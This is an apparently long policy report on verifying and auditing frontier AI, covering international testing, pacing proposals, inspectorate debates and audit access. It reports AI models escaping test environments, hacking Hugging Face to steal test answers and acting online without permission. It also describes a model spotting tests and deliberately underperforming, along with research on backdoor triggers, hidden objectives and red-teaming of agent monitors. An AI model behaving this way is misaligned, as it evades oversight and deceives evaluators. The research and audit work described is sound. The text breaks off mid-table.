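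The network develops testing methods but does not certify anyone. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which the UK AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance explains how to choose tests, bring out a model's full ability, and keep settings and scoring comparable. Members remain free to pursue national aims. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, says the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

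Members have published three joint testing exercises. The second, in February 2025, compared how well models followed safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. It does not list the United States as a participant, although the exercise used cybersecurity test software from the American institute.

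Half of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information, in nine languages. Singapore's institute ran the main tests with simulated tools, so an agent that tried to send stolen data would do no real damage. Institutes elsewhere translated the tasks and checked the results in their own languages. Agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of the English tasks, and results in other languages were slightly worse overall. The two AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. A regulator that relied on automated scoring could therefore reach a different verdict from one that used human reviewers.

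The cybersecurity half came closer to testing whether different countries would get the same result. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia agreed on a common set-up and ran two openly available models on two sets of hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Each institute then changed particular settings to measure their effect, so the exercise does not show how closely three regulators would agree if they tested a model independently.

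It does show how much chance can matter. On a set of 79 puzzles called InterCode, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39. Suppose that 40 of the puzzles are coin tosses and the rest always come out the same way. The typical random error in the overall score is then:

One attempt per puzzle: √(40 × 0.25) ÷ 79 ≈ 4 percentage points

Ten attempts per puzzle: √(40 × 0.25 ÷ 10) ÷ 79 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

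If two regulators used identical software, their scores for the same model would differ by four or five points on average with one attempt per puzzle, and by about one and a half points with ten. If the legal limit were 50 per cent, a model with a true score of 48 could easily pass in one country and fail in another.

Repeating the test reduces this kind of error but does not remove differences in method. According to UK AISI, earlier exercises found that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". In the cybersecurity tests, most changes made little difference, though one model did worse when the institutes increased the randomness of its answers. Faults in the test computers also affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the failed tasks, which may have made the models look less capable than they were.

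Agreement between institutes would mean less if only a few of them could run the tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, examined the role of all ten members in the three exercises. The lead institutes ran the models each time, including on the new fraud tasks that Kenya wrote for the third exercise. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, and the documents do not show whether they chose this role. Automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the Kiswahili speakers to notice the errors but did not control the scoring method. A regulator in that position would depend on another country's tests even if the IAIO certified it.

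### Certified on paper

A state could pass the IAIO's review even if its most important AI project was exempt from the rules. The plan covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A government could put its leading developer's next training run under the defence ministry and keep its certificate. The plan would cover a state-owned civilian developer, but the same government would own the company, regulate it, and want it to beat foreign rivals.

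Trager and colleagues deliberately limited their proposal to civilian AI because private companies were doing most frontier development in 2023, and they expected serious risks to appear there first. They thought military agreements would take longer and that civilian rules could serve as a testing ground for them. They also point out that the nuclear model has a similar gap, since IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons.

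The plan deals better with an exemption hidden within civilian law. A review like FATF's would examine the regulator's record, so a state that had never refused or questioned its largest company's applications would have to explain why. Other governments could also make their own assessments, as the US aviation regulator does. But these checks work best against states that need access to foreign markets. Withdrawing a certificate from the United States or China would oblige every other member to ban a great many goods, and few governments would be willing to do that. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. They also suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the most advanced AI states, which would give the states that most need checking a say in the result.

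As an optional part of the plan, the IAIO could keep a register of who owns AI chips and where they are, which would give it some information about military projects. If a state had bought a million chips and its licensed data centres held 600,000, the IAIO would know that the other 400,000 were elsewhere. The government could reply that they were for military use, and the IAIO would have no right to investigate further.

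## The case for building the tools before the treaty

Neither an international inspectorate nor a body that certifies national regulators could yet prove to a suspicious government what the AI chips in a data center had been used for. Some researchers and AI developers therefore want engineers to build and test verification methods now, before governments settle what to agree on or who should enforce it.

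The argument for building the tools first is mostly about timing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) reports that the most optimistic experts the board consulted thought verification built into AI hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale. MIRI's researchers estimate that the United States leads China by six months. If the American government ordered the tools only once it wanted a slowdown, it would have to hold back for two years, four times the length of that lead, or keep racing until the tools were ready. If the tools were built early and never needed, the only loss would be some research money.

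### A request from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz 2026) reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to set the pace of automated AI development.

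The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

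A copy of the list, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The total was 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories' seniority is more striking than their number, which is a small fraction of the workforce. A first-day count quoted by Mowshowitz, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

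They had reason to worry. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

The signatories agreed on little beyond the request itself, as the comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped the governance part would stay small. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. People who would not sign the same treaty could still sign a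 request for tools, which helps explain the support. For the same reason, that support might not survive a draft treaty.

### Washington's answer

On 26 September, after Xi's state visit, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to other "hoaxes". He also said he would rather not combine efforts with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He was not discussing verification research, but his objection would apply to it, since any joint project opens something up to the other side.

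Three days later Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). At the launch of the industry accord the same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules in Shenzhen on the grounds that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

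The new US-China dialogue is a more promising place for the work. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Verification was already a practical need. Amodei had announced a precautionary slowdown that month and Altman had scaled back OpenAI's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but Beijing had no agreed way to check either promise.

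### From a goal to a claim someone can check

Xi and many Western officials say they want AI to stay under human control. No instrument can measure that, so somebody has to turn the goal into narrower claims that evidence could disprove. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this step. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published the paper on 24 November. Its twelve authors are scholars from China and the West, including Saad Siddiqui of the Forum; Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, who study international relations in China; and Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who studies technology and great-power rivalry.

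*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples of checkable claims: that a group of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones, that the model on those chips is a particular one that has passed certain tests, and that a training run is following code and data the parties agreed on beforehand. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field and is building a pilot system to check such claims. The start-up Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its test equipment.

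Turning a policy goal into a claim that inspectors can check can lose part of the goal. Suppose two governments want to slow automated AI research and agree that certain chips will not be used for training. The operator could keep that promise and still use those chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model that design a better training method, because running a finished model is not training. The governments would also need to verify which model was running, and probably what tasks it was doing. Each additional check would reveal more of the company's business.

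Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The methods in the UN board's brief fit these headings fairly well:

| Approach | Examples from the UN board's brief |
|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Auditors with some access to the developer; legal protection for employees who report false claims |
| Proof-based | Software records that are hard to falsify, perhaps with the help of cryptography |
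| Infrastructure-based | Chips that report on their own work; tamper-detecting power meters; data centres that rival states build and guard together |

Auditors can start soonest, but they need access, and others have to trust their findings. Hardware could reduce the need for that trust, but it is the least certain of the three. The views of the UN board's experts ranged from the two-year estimate to a belief that hardware verification good enough for rival states is impossible. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. This uncertainty is a good reason to run trials before a treaty depends on the tools, without promising that they will work.

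The UN board consulted experts including Baker, Brundage, Scher and Trager, whose proposals for inspection and auditing differ a great deal. Their participation suggests people can want the same tools for different institutions. It also means the brief is not an independent check on their optimism.

### The precedent of the nuclear tests

Advocates of building the tools first often point to the Cold War. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It did not take effect for sixteen years, largely because American officials doubted they could tell whether a test exceeded the limit.

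Seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet explosion from the tremor it sent through the ground, using a relation of roughly this form:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of *a* depends on the rock at the test site. The rock beneath the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than the rock beneath the American site in Nevada, which raised *a* by about 0.35. Applying the Nevada value to a Soviet test would therefore overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, based partly on estimates that many seismologists thought were too high.

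In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site. The two governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August to measure an American explosion, and American scientists went to Kazakhstan in September to measure a Soviet one. The Americans favoured a method that required access to the site. They lowered an electrical cable into the ground near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet officials preferred seismic readings. The experiment let each side compare the two methods on the same explosions.

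In June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of the larger tests. The US Senate approved the treaty in September, and it took effect in December. The experiment therefore helped bring into force a treaty that had been stalled for years, which supports the advocates' case, but it did not produce the treaty. The negotiators had known since 1974 that the limit to verify was 150 kilotons, and by 1988 both leaders wanted a result. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, so American inspectors never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

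Amodo also cites Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions. It fits the case for tools first more closely, because it began in 1959, before any treaty limited testing. The first such treaty, in 1963, banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where states thought they could check compliance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree how many inspections to allow, and states went on testing underground.

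### Tools as a reason to wait

The same history also supports the critics, because a government that dislikes a rule can ask for better verification tools before agreeing to it. The Reagan administration declined to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests until it had better ways of verifying the 1974 limit, and the United States and the Soviet Union both kept testing for most of that time.

Some people who fear AI most think the July signatories asked for too little. According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement plays down the danger. Soares argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. On 4 September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a statement on the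 New York State Assembly's website (2026).

Domestic rules could also come before international tools. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with American regulation and extend it abroad later. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. The US government could send its own officials into American companies as soon as Congress authorised it, and it would not need Beijing to trust what they find.

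Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, wants stronger domestic transparency rules first, but he also wants work on international verification to start now because many experts think AI progress could accelerate sharply within two years. Some international measures could start without new technology. The UN board considers advance reporting of large training runs, backed by checks at the companies that rent out computing power, already technically feasible, though it does not assess political feasibility.

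These replies show that building tools need not delay rules, but a government could still use it to delay them. Finishing the tools before choosing the rules would also be difficult, because some tools serve only a single claim. Amodo acknowledges this and asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Engineers can develop general-purpose parts without an answer, but they cannot finish a system for checking a rule that nobody has chosen. The nuclear scientists of 1988 could design for the 150-kiloton limit, and AI engineers will need at least a provisional rule to design for.

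### Whose instruments

A verification device could contain a hidden fault or send secrets home, so each country may see the other's tool as a weapon. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), who teaches at China's Tsinghua University, argues that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. In Dong's view, terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have come to serve industrial policy by protecting some firms and justifying export controls. Washington, meanwhile, gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider can check.

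Dong argues, against the usual advice, that countries can cooperate before they rebuild trust. Cold War arms control began without trust, and scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere could begin the same way, by working out together which abilities to test and what evidence a developer should provide. Verification would have to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong still expects disputes over where to draw the red lines and where the test data come from.

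The UN board proposes that several countries examine the hardware and software for secret back doors. That would ease some of the suspicion, but a joint examination is only as good as the weakest team's ability to find a well-hidden flaw. It would also let each team closely study equipment its rival depends on, which Trump said he did not want.

More modestly, each country could develop its own methods and share selected results. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends limited exchanges on emerging threats and on ways to test for dangerous abilities, through the official dialogue or, on less sensitive subjects, through meetings of non-officials. The countries could take the same approach to verification devices. American and Chinese engineers could each attach their own equipment to the same rack of chips, run a job that both sides knew in advance, and compare the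 readings. Neither side would have to adopt the other's device. The arrangement would resemble the one at the test sites in 1988, except that the engineers could use old chips and a job that contained no secrets. A successful trial would show that the two sides' equipment gives matching readings on a known job. Showing that the equipment could detect cheating would require a harder trial, in which one side tried to deceive the other's equipment.

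## The case against an international inspectorate

Opponents of an international AI inspectorate give four reasons. Some think it could not work, and some think the United States and China will never agree to it. Others say it would do more harm than good, or that it would examine models when the danger lies in what people do with them. A critic can hold one of these views without the others, so someone who is sure that the United States and China will refuse may still want an inspectorate.

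### It could not work

Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, thinks that calls for a comprehensive ban make political sense but that verifying one is technically almost impossible (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 5 October 2026). He pointed out that developers may keep their most advanced work secret, that AI has a huge number of users, and that much of it has both civilian and military uses. It also spreads fast, and engineers can build it into many other systems.

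The number of users matters most to an agency that tries to police how people use AI. An agency that dealt only with the few companies training the largest models could ignore nearly all users, but it would still have difficulty with secrecy and military use.

Kozyulin's argument is much stronger if dangerous abilities soon stop depending on a few large sites. Suppose a model that can attack power grids takes 100,000 chips to develop today, and better methods halve that number every eight months. After four years, which governments might spend negotiating the inspectorate, six halvings would have cut the number to about 1,600.

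The dispute therefore depends on whether dangerous abilities will keep requiring more computing power than anyone can easily hide. Kozyulin would look right if small teams regularly matched frontier models within a year using a few hundred chips. He would look wrong if those teams fell further behind, or if searchers could reliably find a cluster that a cooperating government had hidden to test them.

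Supporters can also reply that an inspectorate could be worth having if it made cheating slower, more expensive and riskier, even if some cheats escaped. That would satisfy Belfield but not Scher and colleagues, who think there might be no recovering from a single failure. This argument seems better than the political one that states sometimes accept imperfect verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it, so the precedent probably helps the sceptics more.

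### The United States and China will not agree

An international inspectorate would face obstacles even before countries began negotiating. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) explain that even a slowdown led by American companies would require the companies to agree on what slowing down means and how to check it, and the government to make the agreement binding. Leicht argues that almost as much risk would remain if one major developer stayed out. Some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. China's foreign ministry also rejected the idea, describing Amodei's September appeal for a slower pace as "fearmongering".

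AI is also harder to bargain away than a weapon. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* explains that the Chinese government sees AI as a crucial driver of "comprehensive national power" and is putting it into surveillance, consumer products, factories, the armed forces and science. A limit on AI might affect all of these at once, whereas a state can give up one type of missile and keep the rest of its strength. American politicians reason similarly. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the values of whoever won the AI race would dominate the technology, so beating China had to come before safety regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*.

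If Cruz is right, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, say 5 against 4 on the scale of the earlier invented example, where racing together scored 2 and holding back alone scored 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p then gains this much by racing:

5p + 2(1 − p) − 4p = 2 − p

If p is 0.8, the gain from cheating is 1.2. If inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the penalty needed to deter cheating must exceed 1.2 ÷ 0.3, or 4, which is the entire value of mutual restraint. Sceptics can fairly ask who would impose a penalty of that size on the United States or China.

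The two governments may not fear the same risks from AI. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis sees no realistic path to an AI agreement, because the two sides define risk differently and Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. In the same paper, Elly Rostoum cites a discouraging precedent. The two countries agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, and she thinks that deal has pretty much lost whatever force it had.

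According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the officials in the American and Chinese governments who know how to test models tend not to be the ones with authority. This problem would remain even if the two presidents trusted each other. The main American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines models only by voluntary agreement and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days in the job. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

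The first official AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed later that year that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks did not continue after the US administration changed. The Asia Society expects the new dialogue to produce technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures over a year or two, not a single arms-control treaty. Money and new laws could fix the shortage of qualified officials, so the argument is mainly that agreement will come late.

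Besides declining to join, the US administration set out in September to persuade the G20 countries not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). It did sign the Delhi Declaration at India's AI summit in February, along with China and the EU, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The administration seems willing to sign a non-binding declaration but not to create a body with powers.

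China's position is less clear. After the September summit, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, but *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his stance with Xi's. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Yet *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that neither China nor the United States gave its support when the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures that month. China is also developing its own World AI Cooperation Organization. It has not offered to let foreign inspectors in, though a country could accept inspections without agreeing to slow AI development.

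Guterres answered the sceptics by saying that Cold War rivals also recognised the need to manage a shared threat to their existence (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). AI may pose a similar threat. Emily Otto, who contributed to the same collection as Allison, thinks both governments would frantically try to stop an AI that was improving itself out of control. Some steps would not need a treaty. Prescott (2026) argues in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that even parallel measures, which each country takes on its own territory, could reduce the risk. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also sees a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers.

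Agreement depends on whether the American and Chinese governments come to fear AI itself more than they fear each other's lead. Singer thinks Beijing may change its mind when Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is a useful test, but the American evidence so far favours the sceptics, since a summer of alarming incidents at American companies did not move Trump. When the current administration predicts that no agreement is possible, it is partly predicting that it will refuse one. Trump's successor might think differently, and House Democrats have already circulated a letter urging Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*).

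### It would do harm

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, gave the fullest official statement of this view in New Delhi in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He compared AI with nuclear power, which he sees as a source of abundance that the world left unused for decades out of fear. He said that a focus on speculative risks holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that international controls would sacrifice "national self-determination". Trump told the UN in September that he would not stifle AI, which he called "bigger than the industrial revolution".

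Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that companies can have both safety and speed. Speaking in San Francisco on 15 September, he called safety an engineering problem. In his view, companies can manage the risks with a good enough test environment, and they can decline to release a product they have not shown to be safe. *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"* (정, 2026) reports that he thinks the market already disciplines companies, so governments need no new laws. Nvidia would sell fewer chips under a limit on computing, so his argument should be checked carefully, though it may still be right.

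How much an inspectorate would slow innovation depends on what it does. The MIRI agreement would stop frontier training for decades, and anyone who expects large benefits from AI should count that as an enormous loss. A review before release might delay a model by only a few weeks. The administration's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing certain models. The argument that short reviews slow growth will look weak if companies that take part keep pace with those that don't. Longer queues and cancelled projects would support it.

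Inspection could favour established companies, because an audit would take a larger share of a smaller company's budget. If an audit cost $20 million, a developer that spends $10 billion a year would pay 0.2 per cent of its budget, while a challenger that spends $200 million would pay 10 per cent. A threshold exempts small companies only until they grow large enough to compete at the frontier, which is when the leaders would most like them to be delayed. A general slowdown could also keep the leading companies in the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic are among them, so their support for pacing doesn't show that the rules would be fair to everyone else. A public fund could pay for audits, and the number of new companies reaching the frontier would show whether that was enough.

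The most serious objection is that the agency itself could become dangerous. Kratsios warned that centralised management in the name of safety increases the risk of "tyrannical control". He did not describe how this might happen, but it is easy to imagine. An agency able to stop any large training run would know where the world's AI chips were and how they were being used. Its officials could delay one country's model and approve another's, and voters could not remove them. If a few governments captured the agency, they could keep the most powerful technology for themselves and justify this on safety grounds. The agency proposed in the MIRI draft would start close to that position, with the United States and China as the only members of its executive council.

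This charge and Kozyulin's are hard to answer together. An inspectorate with weak powers would miss hidden projects, but each power governments added to find them would make the agency more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

Supporters reply that a few people already hold great power over AI. At the UN in September, President Lula of Brazil warned of a handful of technology companies running "a race with no ethical boundaries", and Macron wanted public capacity to audit models so that countries need not depend on a few private actors, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Lula's support for regulation is also in tension with Kratsios's claim to be defending developing countries.

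National governments can abuse such power too. In the summer of 2026, the US administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, then quickly lifted them. Roytburg reported that Trump has since written of his "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, singling out Amodei. A sceptic can still answer that American courts and voters restrain a president, and that an international agency would need equivalent restraints from the start.

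The strength of this objection therefore depends largely on whether states can give an agency enough power to detect cheating without letting it control the industry. They could limit inspectors to establishing facts and leave all penalties to governments, or make the agency's powers expire unless members renewed them. If inspectors could still find a hidden project under a draft treaty with such limits, that would answer much of the objection. The sceptics would have the better case if every workable draft required secret files, emergency bans and officials whom nobody could dismiss.

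### It would inspect the wrong thing

An inspector who examined only a model would learn little about the harm it might do, because that depends on who uses it, which tools they connect to it and what happens when it makes a mistake. A hospital can use a model to summarise patients' records, and a criminal gang can use the same model to write convincing fraudulent emails. Regulators of medicine, banking and transport already understand the settings they oversee, and they can measure errors among real patients or customers. They can also deal with small or old models, which a training threshold would miss.

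Kratsios favours this approach. He told the Delhi summit that rules for particular uses and sectors are best for adoption, and that governance must be local because it serves "the particular needs and interests of particular people". According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), Trump has proposed to monitor AI through the Justice Department, which suggests that he would rely largely on existing law. Experts at a roundtable described in Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) similarly wanted researchers to move from general talk about AI to analysing particular applications, although they were not discussing how to regulate it.

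For most everyday harms this seems right, and an international inspectorate would be a clumsy way to prevent a biased hiring decision. Altman and his co-authors left such matters to individual countries in 2023. The approach works less well when the user intends harm. Someone designing a pathogen will not seek a health regulator's approval, and prosecutors can act only afterwards, if they find the person. It would also be wasteful for dozens of regulators to test the same model for the same dangerous ability.

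A more basic difficulty is that some of the harm in 2026 came before the models had any customers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic also disclosed in July that internal models had hacked outside sites, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. Both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. In September Huang proposed good test environments as the answer. Less than two weeks later, in late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models because one had broken out of its test environment and acted on the internet without permission, as Prescott recounts.

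Defenders of use-based rules could treat internal testing as one more use and require companies to secure it, as laboratories must secure dangerous germs. This amendment is reasonable, but it would send an inspector into the developer's buildings before a product exists, which is much of what the inspectorate's supporters want. A national regulator could inspect domestic companies, so the case for an international one depends on whether an escaped model could do grave damage in other countries before anyone stopped it. A UN scientific panel that studied the Hugging Face incident found a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

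Better records could narrow the disagreement. AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved in unexpected and sometimes troubling ways, according to a news report that Prescott cites. Independent investigators could sort these by origin and potential damage. If nearly all the serious ones involved customers' products, that would support regulating use. If many began inside the companies, a regulator that waited for a product to reach the market would act too late.

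## How much access an audit needs

Whether an auditor answers to a regulator, a private firm or an international inspectorate, someone has to decide how much of the company's work the auditor can see. The company could only let auditors type questions into its finished product, or it could also give them the model's weights and training logs and let them work alongside its engineers.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues started much of the current debate with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs can miss serious faults and often can't explain the ones they find. They held that a rigorous audit also needs access to the model's internals and information about how the company built and uses the model.

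### What each kind of access can answer

Black-box access is enough to find out whether a model does something dangerous when a tester asks it to. Testers might give it 200 hacking puzzles and count how many it solves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Such access works on any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and produces evidence about the system itself instead of the company's description of it. But the paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, found strong signs that a pre-release copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was in a test, and evidence that it sometimes underperformed on purpose.

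If a finished product refuses all 100 of a tester's questions about growing a dangerous virus, a black-box test also can't show whether the model doesn't know the answers or the company's filters blocked them. To find out, testers need a version with the filters switched off, and ideally a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. If that version gives 60 good answers, the public's safety depends on the safeguards, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters. Brundage and colleagues consider tests without safeguards necessary for putting an upper limit on a system's risks.

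Even a helpful-only model may perform below its real ability, because nobody has trained it for the task or because it is holding back. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples, can reveal more of that ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them without it. A few good worked examples were often enough to restore the hidden ability. But testers can't write good examples of a task that no expert knows how to do. Rewarding the model for correct answers can sometimes replace the examples, though less reliably. A company can let testers fine-tune a model on its servers without giving them the weights.

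White-box access helps with faults that no ordinary test happens to trigger. Imagine that someone has planted a secret three-word phrase that makes a model put security holes in the code it writes. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 words, an auditor with black-box access who tried every phrase would need this long:

100,000³ = 10^15 phrases

10^15 ÷ 1,000 tests a second = 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years

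An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate how each small change to a phrase would affect the output, and keep the changes that make insecure code more likely. This search may still fail, but it works much better than guessing phrases.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues compared black-box and deeper access directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting flaws in the automated judges used in training, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the goal. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find it. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access, but four teams is a small sample, and the experiment doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful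 teams had both.

Auditors cannot learn what a company does with a model by studying the model alone. They might approve the flagship product without hearing of an internal research model with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter a week after the audit, or secure its public service well but leave its weights poorly guarded. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for judging the whole by one sound part. To avoid these errors, auditors need to interview staff and see documents, logs and the systems the company uses internally.

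*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an audit with this kind of access. One investigator came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the other from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. From 21 July to 11 August 2026 they examined the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to estimate what share of the agents' work OpenAI was monitoring, and whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitors. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, OpenAI told METR that it had patched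 those affecting production, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor looking for a hidden ability needs deep access to the model, but checking a claim about monitoring requires access to the company. For example, questioning the agents or inspecting their weights would not have shown how many of them OpenAI was monitoring. That information was in the code, the settings and what the engineers knew.

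### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access, time and trust. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditors assume | Main access | Time and rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
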